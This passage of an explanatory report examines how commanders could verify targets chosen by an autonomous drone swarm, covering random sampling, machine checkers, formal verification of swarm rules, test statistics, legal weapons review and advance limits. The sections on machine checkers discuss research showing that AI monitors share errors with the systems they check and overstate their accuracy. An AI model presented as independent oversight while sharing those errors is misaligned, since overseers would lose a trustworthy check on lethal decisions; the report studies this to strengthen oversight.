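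A summary also has to make clear to the person approving an attack whether a human or a drone chose the targets. Breaking Defense describes a Pentagon video in which the narrator says a leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit" before three others attack. But Auterion, which makes the software, said a human operator had designated the targets.

Better displays can make the hidden details easier to reach. *FleetScape* (2026) presents a fleet on a three-dimensional map with layers of mission, safety and environmental data. In a simulated building inspection, six experienced pilots supervised up to 15 drones, and the display helped them follow the situation and understand when they or the software had control. The study was small and did not involve choosing targets. Extra layers help only if the commander has time to open them, and spending five seconds on the details of each of the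 72 grouped targets would take six minutes.

### Checking a random sample

To check a sample, reviewers fully examine some of the 80 nominations, which software picks at random. The selection has to be random because reviewers in a hurry might otherwise choose the targets with the clearest pictures. The force should decide beforehand what it will do if reviewers find a mistake.

Suppose D of the N nominations are wrong and reviewers check n of them. If reviewers recognise every wrong target they examine, the chance of finding at least one is:

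1 − C(N − D, n) ÷ C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With only one wrong target, the formula reduces to n ÷ N, so a 95% chance of finding it requires checking 76 of the 80 targets, which saves just one reviewer. If four targets are wrong, 42 checks are enough, because the chance of missing all four is 73,815 ÷ 1,581,580, or about 4.7%.

| Wrong targets among the 80 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Reviewers needed | Wrong targets left unchecked, on average |
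|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 26 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 42 | 14 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 24 | 8 | 5.6 |

Checking a sample reveals serious problems quickly, but it is a poor way to remove them. When a plan has more wrong targets, reviewers need fewer checks to find one, but more wrong targets remain among those they did not examine. If there are four wrong targets and reviewers make 42 checks, they have a 7% chance of finding all four.

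Reviewer errors lower the chance of finding a mistake. If reviewers recognise a wrong target nine times out of ten, even checking all 80 gives only a 90% chance of finding a single mistake, so no sample can reach 95%.

Suppose reviewers check 42 of the original 80 targets and find nothing wrong. The commander can be fairly confident that fewer than four of the 80 were wrong, since four or more would have produced a clean sample less than 5% of the time. But if three were wrong, all three would be among the 38 unchecked targets about 10% of the time, so the clean result doesn't rule out three errors.

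Checking a sample is not enough for target verification, because the attacker's duty to verify applies to each target. A factory can often rely on a sample because it can replace a faulty light bulb after selling it. A sample of the swarm's targets can be used to estimate how often its software is wrong, but not to tell whether target 61, which nobody checked, is an ammunition lorry or a delivery van.

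If reviewers find a wrong target and remove it from the list, the unchecked targets may still include others. One mistake in 42 checks suggests an error rate of about 2.4%, so the 38 unchecked targets would contain about 0.9 mistakes on average. A sensible rule would be to call off the attack on every unchecked target. The force could also plan a smaller attack from the start, limited to the 42 targets that reviewers had checked and approved.

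Reviewers can use their time better if they know where mistakes are likely. If all four wrong targets are among 20 lorries in a town, seven reviewers can check every lorry and find all four errors. This works only if the force is right about which targets are risky, because nobody would check the other 60 targets.

Sampling can be more useful over many attacks. If reviewers check 299 randomly chosen nominations and find no mistakes, the force can say with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 1%. At 42 checks per attack, reaching 299 would take eight attacks. The result would apply to the next attack only if the district, the software and the enemy's methods of deception were similar to those in the earlier ones.

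### Using a second machine as a checker

A second machine can examine all 80 nominations and pass the doubtful ones to people. If it flags ten, the human checks take 300 seconds in total. Three reviewers have 315 seconds between them, which is just enough if they can divide the work evenly. If reviewers can't split a check between them, the force needs four reviewers.

Suppose again that four of the 80 targets are wrong. The checker flags 90% of the wrong targets and 8% of the correct ones, about ten in all. If reviewers judge all of those correctly, they catch 3.6 of the four mistakes on average. This is a very good result for three or four people, but there is still a 34% chance that at least one wrong target gets through.

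The reviewers may also need longer than 30 seconds, because the checker gives them the hardest cases. If each case takes a minute, one reviewer can finish only one in the usable time, and the force needs ten people instead of four. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) warns against giving people decisions without enough time or information, and compares this to a self-driving car that unexpectedly hands control back to its driver in difficult motorway traffic. The driver may then be blamed for a failure that the car's designers caused.

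### When both machines make the same mistake

The benefit depends on the second system finding the first one's mistakes. Suppose it makes the same mistake as the first on two of the four wrong targets. It has a 90% chance of flagging each of the other two, so reviewers catch an average of 1.8 mistakes and 2.2 get through. If it makes the same mistake on all four, reviewers catch none.

In that last case, the checker still flags about six correct targets. The reviewers would examine them, find nothing wrong and probably conclude that the swarm had done well. The commander therefore cannot tell from a short list of doubtful targets alone whether the plan is good or the checker has missed the same things as the swarm.

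Research on language models suggests that shared errors are common even between models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did accurate models in general.

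Kim and colleagues also tested using one model to grade another. The grading model tended to overstate the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. A machine checking target labels could likewise approve a wrong label because it would have chosen the same one.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. If the errors are equally large, averaging three models with a correlation of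 0.77 reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent models. Averaging three people with a correlation of 0.2 would reduce it about as much as averaging 2.1 independent people.

These studies tested language models on text, and some of the models are now old, so the numbers should not be used directly in a calculation about drones recognising lorries. But the studies are good evidence that buying the checker from another company does not make its errors independent. Anyone claiming independence needs to measure it on the kinds of target the swarm will face.

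Giving the checker different information may help more than buying it from a different manufacturer. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) discusses AI systems that review AI-written code. Without a separate statement of what the code should do, the reviewing system can only compare the code with itself. A second image-recognition program looking at the same photograph of a lorry has much the same problem. A heat image, an intercepted radio signal or a recent record of who uses the building next door would be more useful to the checker.

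The Minab investigation suggests that people can also rely on a machine check that nobody has properly set up. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, says some US Central Command staff expected Palantir's Maven software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir has said it is not responsible for identifying such deficiencies, and the report found no evidence that the software was at fault.

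Palantir has since built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets, and Central Command has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Such tools could catch a similar mistake if they use recent images or notes that the main database lacks, but a tool that reads only the same outdated record would probably confirm the mistake. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence about the school, but that it sped up the use of that intelligence in a decision and reduced the opportunities to verify it.

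A human reviewer may be a better check than another machine, even though people share errors too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a checker is valuable when it struggles with different cases than the system it checks. People and AI models learn in different ways from different data, and some evidence suggests that they also fail differently. For example, small changes to images that reliably fool image-recognition software affect people much less, and the effect on people is measurable only under severe time limits. A person who has one second to review each of a swarm's targets may therefore lose some of this advantage.

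### Whether explanations help

Software can also display the reasons for its proposals. For example, it might show that drone 140 has replaced drone 12 because drone 140 is the nearest one with a suitable warhead. That would help an operator follow what the swarm is doing, but it would not help them judge whether target 37 is lawful.

An explanation of the identification is more useful if it gives a reviewer something to check. For the lorry, the screen could show that the label comes from one image taken 14 minutes ago, that the cargo is not visible and that no other sensor supports the label. The reviewer could then ask for another image or reject the target. A sentence such as "the vehicle matches a military supply pattern" adds very little, but automation bias may still make it persuasive.

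Explanations written by a language model need the same scrutiny as its plans. Ji and colleagues let operators read the model's reasoning, which can expose a wrong assumption about the task. But the reasoning comes from the same model and data as the plan, so both may treat a grocery lorry as military. In that case, a clear explanation would help the operator follow the plan's logic without revealing that the target is wrong.

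A reviewer who reads 240 words a minute would also need more than 13 minutes to read 80 explanations of 40 words each.

There is still only weak evidence that explanations help people reject wrong targets under a two-minute deadline. Ji and colleagues' gains in speed and workload came from their whole system rather than from explanations alone, and *FleetScape* tested a display for inspecting buildings.

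### How the methods compare

The table assumes that four of the 80 targets are wrong, that people make no mistakes in a 30-second check and that nobody splits a check. All the human work has to fit into 105 seconds.

| Method | People needed | Wrong targets caught | Wrong targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every target | 27 | All 4 | None |
| Approve a summary and check 8 exceptions | 4 | Those on the exceptions list. The commander may also notice duplicates and overlapping strikes. | Any that the software has placed in a group, possibly all 4 |
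| Check a random sample of 42 | 14 | 2.1 on average, with a 95% chance of at least one | 1.9 on average |
| Use a machine checker whose errors are independent | 4 | 3.6 on average | 0.4 on average |
| Use a machine checker that shares half the errors | 3 or 4 | 1.8 on average | 2.2 on average |
| Use a machine checker that shares all the errors | 2 or 3 | None | All 4 |

A force can combine the methods so that one helps expose the failures of another. Suppose the machine checker flags ten targets, and reviewers examine those ten plus 17 chosen at random from the 70 it passed. Nine reviewers can finish these 27 checks in time. If all four wrong targets are among the 70, the reviewers have a 68% chance of finding at least one. Finding one would be a good reason to stop trusting the checker and call off the attack on every target that no person had examined.

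## Testing and proving a swarm's behaviour before launch

A force can spend years checking the software that will choose its targets, even if it may have only two minutes to check 80 targets during an attack. Engineers can specify what the swarm must and must not do, simulate the swarm, fly it on a test range and prove mathematically what can be proved. An authority can then certify it for particular uses. This work can show how the swarm will respond to orders and limits, and give some idea of how often its choices will be wrong, but it can't verify an individual target.

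### Writing rules that software can check

Testing and proof both start with a specification, and ordinary language is usually too vague for one. "The swarm must stay in contact" does not specify with whom, or how quickly a drone must restore a lost connection. *Monitoring Spatially Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems with Alternating Finite Automata* (2025) gives a precise version for simulated drones, in which an isolated drone has one second to get back within two radio hops of another drone or a ground station. *STL-GO* (2025) presents a formal language for such rules. One example requires every drone within a mile of a chosen drone to be able to sense it or communicate with it.

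*Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled By Epistemic Process Calculus* (2025) includes a case study in which three drones under ground control attack one target. The model records whether each drone has received the attack command and whether it has hit the target, but it assumes that the target is the right one. Checking a model like this can reveal a drone that attacks without a command, but not one that attacks the wrong target.

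### How a model checker looks for a violation

Model checking tests whether a rule holds in everything a simplified model of a system can do. One such rule is that no drone attacks after receiving a stop order.

1. Engineers describe one drone as a set of states, such as searching, flying to a target, attacking and stopped, and list the events that move it from one state to another.
2. They write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time: G(stop → G ¬attack). G means "now and at every later moment", so the formula reads: whenever a drone has received a stop order, it never begins an attack from then on.
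3. Software combines the models of all the drones and follows every possible order of events, including late messages and lost drones.
4. If any path breaks the rule, the software displays that path as a counter-example. If none does, the rule holds for everything the model can do.

Suppose the checking software finds this path. Drone 12 receives the order and stops. The enemy then shoots down drone 9, which had not received the order and was heading for target 37. The swarm's software reassigns target 37 to drone 12, and the reassignment message switches drone 12 back to flying, so it attacks. The stop and reassignment functions both worked as intended, and a test team could fly for months without seeing this sequence. Once engineers know about it, they can make stopped drones ignore reassignments and run the check again.

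Dixon, Winfield and colleagues applied the method to the alpha algorithm, a simple way of keeping robots together, in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*. Each robot drives forward, turns round if it has too few neighbours in radio range, and turns in a random direction once it has found them again. They wanted to prove that a robot that lost contact would always regain it. When the robots moved in step, this was true for two robots but not for three. In one counter-example, a robot lost contact, turned round and followed the other two forever at the same speed. Those two still had each other in range, so neither turned back. The researchers reproduced this failure in simulation, and it matched a flaw that earlier work had found.

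Models can be wrong too. Some early versions let one robot move several times before the others reacted, which produced failures that real robots would not show. Engineers therefore have to check whether a counter-example comes from a fault in the algorithm or in the model. They also have to check successful proofs, because the model may leave out a real cause of failure. For example, a model without restarts won't show what happens if a drone's computer restarts in flight and loses its record of the stop order.

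### Why 200 drones are too many to check directly

The number of states a swarm can be in grows exponentially as engineers add drones, a problem called state explosion. On Dixon and colleagues' smallest grid, a robot could be in any of 25 squares, face four ways and be in one of two modes, which makes 200 states. Two robots have 200², or 40,000, combined states, and three have 8 million. Most checks with two robots took less than two minutes, but some with three took several hours.

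If each of the 200 drones in the invented example has only ten states, the swarm has 10²⁰⁰ possible combinations of states. A computer checking a billion combinations a second would need about 10¹⁸³ years to check them all.

Because the drones are identical, engineers can record only how many are in each state. There are C(209, 9), or about 1.8 × 10¹⁵, ways to divide 200 drones among ten states, and the same computer could go through them in about 20 days. These counts are enough to check the stop-order rule, since it makes no difference which drone breaks it.

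Counting helps much less with rules about particular targets. If the model must also record which of the 80 targets each drone is pursuing, a drone has 800 possible states instead of ten, and more than 10²¹⁵ combinations remain even after counting.

### Proofs that cover every swarm size

A proof for exactly 200 drones no longer applies once the enemy shoots one down. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) notes that a property that holds for n robots may not hold for one more or one fewer. It also describes a swarm in which one robot, working perfectly except for wheels that would not turn, held the whole group in place. Engineers therefore have to model damaged drones as well as missing ones.

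Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, found a way to check swarms of every size at once. Their model tracks one or a few robots exactly and, for the rest, records only which states contain at least one robot. If a robot can be in ten states, the rest have 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possibilities. Tracking one robot exactly multiplies this by ten, giving at most 10,230 combinations before adding the surroundings. A rule that holds in this small model holds for a swarm of any size, but a failure may be a false alarm, because the model also allows some behaviour that no actual swarm could produce.

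The software deals with false alarms by looking for a cutoff, a swarm size beyond which adding robots never changes whether a rule holds. For one version of the alpha algorithm, it found a cutoff of three in about nine minutes. It then took 15 seconds to show that three robots could fail to stay connected, so any larger swarm could too.

Without a cutoff, the researchers would have had to check one swarm size after another. The check for five robots took about three minutes, despite 2.76 × 10³⁴ combinations, because the software handles huge groups of combinations together instead of listing them. The check for seven robots ran out of time. Some swarms have no cutoff, and the search for one may then never end.

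### Can anyone verify emergent behaviour?

According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the collective behaviour of swarms cannot be validated or verified, so using them may violate international law. Verbruggen argues more narrowly that checking each drone's program separately does not verify what the group will do. She considers verifying the group difficult but not fundamentally impossible.

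Herd, Luck and colleagues (2015) note in *Approximate verification of swarm-based systems* that emergent phenomena, by definition, cannot be reduced to the properties of the parts. Engineers therefore cannot verify a swarm's emergent behaviour by checking the parts alone, but they can check a model that includes how the parts interact, as Dixon and colleagues did.

In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio define emergence in a way that software can check. A property is emergent if there is some number t such that every swarm of at least t robots has it. Unlike the search for a cutoff, their procedure always finishes. It calculates a swarm size at which the answer stops changing, so one check at that size gives the answer for all larger swarms.

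For another algorithm that gathers robots, on a grid of 25 squares, the size was 16. The researchers asked whether all the robots would eventually form one permanently connected group and know that they had. They conclude that this fails for every swarm of 16 or more, writing that any suitable model checker "would return false" for 16. That is plausible, because software can sometimes find a single failing run quickly. But proving that a swarm of 16 has no failing runs could be far harder, since their own software ran out of time on seven robots running the alpha algorithm.

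Verification also has a mathematical limit. In *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017) proved that safety is undecidable for robots that move at different times around a ring of unspecified size, which means no single procedure can give the right answer for every possible algorithm. Such a procedure does exist if the robots move in step. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano faced the same limit with swarms that behave partly at random, but built a partial procedure that worked on several examples.

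Undecidability means that some swarm designs may be impossible to verify with any available method, and a buyer can refuse those designs. Engineers can still verify particular swarms. For example, *Verifying Behaviour of Swarms of Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems* describes two projects that first verified the design of each vehicle and then used the results to verify the group. One involved small swarms of autonomous sea vessels.

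Verifying swarms is getting easier, though unevenly. In 2012 Dixon and colleagues could check three robots, and by 2015 some proofs covered swarms of every size. But those proofs were for identical robots on tiny grids, and the 2025 study of an attack still covered just three drones. None of this work covers 200 armed drones flying among buildings while an enemy jams their radios.

### Estimating with simulations

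When a model is too large to search completely, engineers can use statistical model checking, which means running the model many times at random and counting how often a rule fails. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming*, Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt used this method alongside exhaustive checking on a swarm of flying vehicles searching for a target.

A standard formula gives a sufficient number of runs:

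n ≥ ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Here ε is the acceptable error in the estimate and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. To estimate a failure rate to within one percentage point (ε = 0.01) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), engineers need 18,445 runs, whether the swarm has eight drones or 200. Reducing the margin to a tenth of a point takes about 1.8 million runs.

*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) extends the method from averages to quantiles and to the average of the worst outcomes. This is useful for weapons because a commander would want to distinguish a swarm that endangers one civilian in every attack from one that endangers nobody in 99 attacks and 100 civilians in the next. Both swarms have the same average.

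More simulation runs make an estimate more precise, but they don't make the simulator more realistic. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) warns against treating its results as force requirements for a real engagement. Many studies also use few runs. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) tested language models that controlled ten simulated drones, usually in clear and stable weather, with ten runs for each combination of model and task. Even if all ten runs succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

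### What happened when researchers went outdoors

*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 papers on swarms and similar systems. Only 8% included an outdoor experiment, and 1% tested more than three drones outdoors.

The researchers' own experiment used eight drones. Every half second, software on each drone calculated a box containing all the positions the drone could reach in the next four seconds, and broadcast it to the others. If two boxes overlapped, the software made the drone brake. The researchers ordered all the drones to the same point. The system detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before they would have happened.

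This is an impressive result for a safety method tested in real wind with cheap radios. If the attempts were independent, 140 successes support a failure rate below about 2.1% at 95% confidence. But the attempts came from only six swarm deployments, so they may not have been independent. If all the attempts within a deployment tended to succeed or fail together, the evidence would amount to only six successes, which support a failure rate below 39%.

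The flights also revealed problems that the simulation had missed. The simulated radio network was perfect, but outdoors about 40% of the messages never arrived. Some calculations took three times as long as planned, a problem the researchers fixed before the second round of flights. They estimate that the onboard computers could handle a swarm of almost 4,000 drones, but that the radio network would fail with far fewer.

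Phillips and colleagues compensate for lost messages by repeating them. If 40% of messages are lost and the losses are independent, at least one of five gets through about 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵). If an operator sent a stop order five times, about two of the 200 drones would still miss it on average. Those drones could attack without breaking the rule that engineers had proved, because it applies only to drones that have received the order. Jamming could cause many more drones to miss the order by blocking all five messages at once.

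### How many trials are enough

A force needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that an error rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were p, the chance of n trials without a failure would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, that chance drops below 5% at n = 2,995. If one trial fails, the force needs about 4,740 trials in total for the same result.

The burden depends on whether a trial is a whole attack or a single target.

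| Error rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time needed if a trial is a whole attack and the force flies one a day | Chance of at least one wrong target among 80, if this is the error rate per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 months | 55% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 8 years | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 82 years | 0.8% |

Targets in the same practice attack are not independent trials, because they share the same weather, terrain and software. Counting each target separately would save time, since 38 attacks on 80 targets each would provide more than 3,000 trials. But if all the errors in an attack were shared, its 80 targets would count as one trial, and testing would again take eight years. Flying more copies of the same drone does not solve this. Grosvenor and colleagues cite experience from nuclear plants, where the main worry about several systems failing together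 is a software fault present in every identical copy.

### Why the battlefield is not a larger test range

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble actual use. Suppose the software never misidentifies vehicles like those on the test range, but mistakes half of all civilian lorries with anti-drone cages for military vehicles. The trials included no such lorries, so the software passes all 2,995. If one potential target in 20 in the contested district is a caged civilian lorry, the error rate there is 2.5%, or 25 times the limit that the test seemed to guarantee.

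An enemy will deliberately look for such gaps. Random trials show how often the software fails by chance, but an opponent who finds one disguise that works can use it repeatedly. Testers can partly compensate by having a team try to deceive the swarm, though the team will miss some of the tricks an enemy might use.

Researchers are working on guarantees that still hold when conditions change. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) includes a simulated swarm that flies between 14 obstacles. The swarm's reference speed was 6 in the training data and 5.9 in the test, a change of less than 2%. The mathematics may extend to larger changes, but this one is much smaller than the change a new kind of camouflage would introduce.

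A force that changes its drones within months, as Russia did with the V2U, can't finish an eight-year test of any version. After each update, it has to decide which old test results still apply. A change to the image-recognition software should normally invalidate the results on target identification.

### What a proof takes for granted

Engineers could write a rule that no drone may attack a person unless the software has labelled that person a combatant, and then prove that the swarm always obeys the rule. The swarm could still attack someone whom the software had wrongly labelled a combatant.

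| Rule | What engineers may be able to prove | What the proof takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when ordered | A drone that has received the order begins no new attack. | The order arrives, and the model includes faults such as restarts. |
| Keep apart | Drones brake before they collide. | Positions are accurate and enough messages get through. |
| Stay in the area | No drone attacks outside the set boundary. | The drone knows where it is, even if an enemy fakes satellite signals. |
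| Attack only approved targets | No drone attacks a target number missing from the approved list. | Each number still refers to the object that a person approved. |
| Attack only combatants | No drone attacks a person whom the software has labelled a civilian. | The label is correct. |

Engineers can measure or improve much of what the proof assumes for the first four rules, for instance by testing the radio. For the last rule, however, the proof assumes the answer to the whole legal question.

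In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) uses the philosophy of knowledge to explain why a correct label may not be enough. On the traditional account, a soldier knows that someone is a civilian only if the belief is true and the soldier has good grounds for it. A soldier who sees the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières helping a person might conclude that the person is a civilian. That conclusion could be right, but only by luck, because the charity also treats combatants. Software can also be right by luck, and a test that counts only correct answers would not detect this.

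Testers can check whether a swarm's labels depend on the right facts by changing one fact at a time. Devitt discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. The swarm's label for a man in a field should change when he carries a rifle instead of a shovel, and stay the same when only his coat changes.

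Some relevant facts do not appear in any image. Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former US soldier who writes about autonomous weapons. In Afghanistan, a girl herding goats walked around his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The law might have allowed the soldiers to treat her as a combatant, but they did not target her. A camera would have recorded only a child with goats, and even a correct legal label would not have settled what the soldiers ought to do.

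### The legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. As Devitt summarises them, these legal reviews consider whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, can distinguish combatants from other people and has effects that can be controlled. Verbruggen argues for examining swarms early, because defence projects rarely change course once a government has invested money and prestige in them.

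Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, each state reviews its own weapons. The article does not specify a test method or an acceptable error rate, or require the state to publish the result. Two governments could therefore approve the same swarm on very different evidence.

Reviewers also have to decide what counts as the weapon. Examining a single drone will miss anything that arises from coordination, and results for a swarm of eight don't carry over to a swarm of 200 without a proof or tests that cover the larger size. Changing the composition rule, for example from a majority vote to the any-one rule, can matter more than changing the hardware. A useful approval would therefore specify the range of swarm sizes, the composition rule, the software version and the kinds of place where the force may use the swarm, and it would lapse if any of these changed.

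The United States has its own legal reviews and testing requirements. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, the presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires AI in the field to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to undergo rigorous testing and verification. Testers will still need numerical criteria to judge whether a swarm is "reliable".

### Cummings's case for certification

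Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, wants the main safeguard to be certification instead of human control at the moment of firing. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (*Technology and Society*, 2019), she argues that people under time pressure often cannot exercise "meaningful human control". In 1994, American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation found 130 human errors behind the decision to fire.

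Cummings proposes "meaningful human certification" at two levels. Senior people would certify that a target is legitimate and set the conditions for attacking it. Manufacturers and armed forces would have to prove that the weapon can identify and engage such a target better than a person could in similar circumstances. She wants international standards for this proof, and an end to the rule that protects American manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents.

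She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets the test for buildings and other fixed, well-mapped targets. For moving targets, she judged in 2019 that computer vision was far too unreliable, partly because it failed to recognise vehicles in unusual positions, such as a bus on its side. That evidence is too old to show what current software can do, but evaluators can apply her test to any generation of software.

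The first level can also fail. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The bombing was accurate, but people had chosen the wrong building because of faulty maps and a poor review process. Cummings accepts that such mistakes happen but thinks it is at least clear who is accountable for them.

Her scheme is harder to apply to a swarm that hunts for vehicles. Senior people can certify only a class of target before launch, so the scheme depends almost entirely on its second level, where she sets the strictest standard for moving targets.

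Showing that the software misidentifies fewer targets than people do would take a lot of evidence. If people misidentify 2% of targets and the software 1%, testers need to try each on about 2,300 targets to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The result may depend most on which people the software is compared with. Suppose software misidentifies 5% of vehicles, careful reviewers with 30 seconds per target misidentify 2%, and a lone reviewer with 1.3 seconds per target misidentifies 15%. The software does worse than the careful reviewers but much better than the hurried one. "Similar circumstances" could describe either comparison, and a manufacturer would prefer the second. Whoever certifies the swarm should therefore choose the human reviewers before the tests begin and give them enough time to check each target properly.

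## Setting limits in advance and keeping the power to stop

Certification can establish that a swarm is fit for a certain kind of use, but a commander still has to decide what it may do on a particular day over a particular district. If nobody can examine all 80 targets in two minutes, the commander has to make much of that decision before launch by setting limits on target type, area, duration and number of attacks. The commander can also specify when the drones must refer decisions to a person or withdraw, and keep a way to stop them.

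### What a commander can decide before launch

Some limits are too loose to restrict much. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a Ukrainian manufacturer's account of a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and they killed two Russian soldiers. The launch team had set the number of drones and roughly where they went, but not the type of target, so the instructions would have covered a medic as well as a soldier.

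Airbus (2026) gives an example of a narrower command: "Find all surface-to-air missile systems in the defined area". This command is for reconnaissance, and the drones send back coordinates and a video, so a mistake produces an inaccurate report. If a force gave the same command for an attack, the target type and the area would be the only limits on what the drones could hit.

For the invented swarm, a careful commander might choose settings like these.

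| Limit | Possible setting | What the software still has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Self-propelled howitzers only | Whether a particular vehicle is a howitzer |
| Area | Two stretches of farmland, excluding everything within 300 metres of a house | Where the drone and the target are |
| Duration | 20 minutes from launch | The time |
| Number of attacks | Ten, until a person releases more | A count that all the drones share |
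| Ask a person | The vehicle is partly hidden or close to another vehicle | Noticing this |
| Withdraw | Someone appears near the target, tracking breaks, or too few drones remain for a vote | Noticing this |

The first four limits are easier to enforce than the last two, because a drone can measure time and position more reliably than it can recognise a child behind a wall. A commander who expects the software to miss civilians should therefore set a smaller area instead of relying on the drones to withdraw.

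An area limit also has to allow for drones that miss. The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 crashed into a wall before reaching the petrol station, and its wreckage killed them, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026).

### The limits the Red Cross proposes

In 2021 the ICRC proposed four groups of limits for any autonomous weapon that it did not want to ban outright:

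- limits on the type of target, such as allowing only objects that are military by nature
- limits on duration, area and scale, partly so that a person can exercise judgement about a specific attack
- limits on the situation, such as allowing use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects
- requirements for human supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

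The ICRC's 2026 paper is stricter than its 2021 position, which gave the absence of civilians as an example of a limit on use. The paper presents it as the limit itself, and also calls for weapons to self-destruct or self-neutralise where necessary. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain.

Target types are limited to objects whose legal status will stay the same between launch and strike, because nobody will reassess it in that time. A radar meets this condition over a 20-minute gap, but a lorry may not, because it could change hands.

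The ICRC points out that armed forces already accept many of these constraints. They typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and an operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. The exception is the landmine, which the ICRC counts as a simple autonomous weapon. A mine stays in one place, but it may have no time limit and no off switch, and anyone who steps on it can set it off. States first restricted anti-personnel mines and later prohibited them.

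Under the 2026 limits, the commander could not send the swarm over a district where people still live. The same 200 drones might be acceptable over farmland that everyone has left, if they attacked only howitzers and an operator could stop them. The limits would rule out many of the attacks for which armies want swarms, as the ICRC intends.

### Advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes the "advance control directive" as a careful way for a commander to authorise a machine's future actions for a period when people can't usefully intervene, because events move too fast or the machine is out of contact. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

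The planning would go roughly as follows:

1. Staff collect information about their own forces, the enemy, and the likely weather and terrain.
2. They build a simulated battlefield that includes the autonomous machines.
3. The commander works through scenarios with lawyers and experts in simulation, decision-making, technology and operations. They slow down fast decisions until people can follow each one.
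4. They compare ways of reaching the objective, and decide what the machines may do and what should trigger each action.
5. They write the orders, send them in simulation and check that the machines receive and interpret them correctly.
6. They study the results, adjust the limits and repeat the process before the commander signs.

During the operation, software compares what the sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive. It acts within the authorised limits and keeps a record, which it sends to the commander once it regains contact.

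Slowing the simulation could help a lot with a swarm. If staff ran the two-minute attack at one-thirtieth of its speed, it would last an hour, giving them 45 seconds per target. They could find out why the software sent drone 140 after a particular lorry and change the settings. But because the lorries would be simulated, staff would learn how the swarm tends to choose, not whether its next real choice is right.

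Devitt suggests nine items for the directive. It would describe the machine, the conditions it needs, the missions it may carry out and the legal rules that apply. It would record the commander's goals and appetite for risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also cover safety procedures, damaged machines and record-keeping. Devitt leaves the limits to each state, so a directive could contain all nine items and still permit an attack on every lorry in a town. A useful directive would also need an expiry time and a tested way to cancel it.

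Devitt acknowledges the warning from medicine, where plenty of evidence shows that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and few conversations cover enough of what might happen. Devitt replies that machines are easier to plan for than patients, since designers can restrict what they do and a machine will not change its mind about the agreement. That is true, but a doctor can stop and think when a directive doesn't fit the situation, whereas a drone will withdraw only if someone has anticipated the misfit and programmed it to do so.

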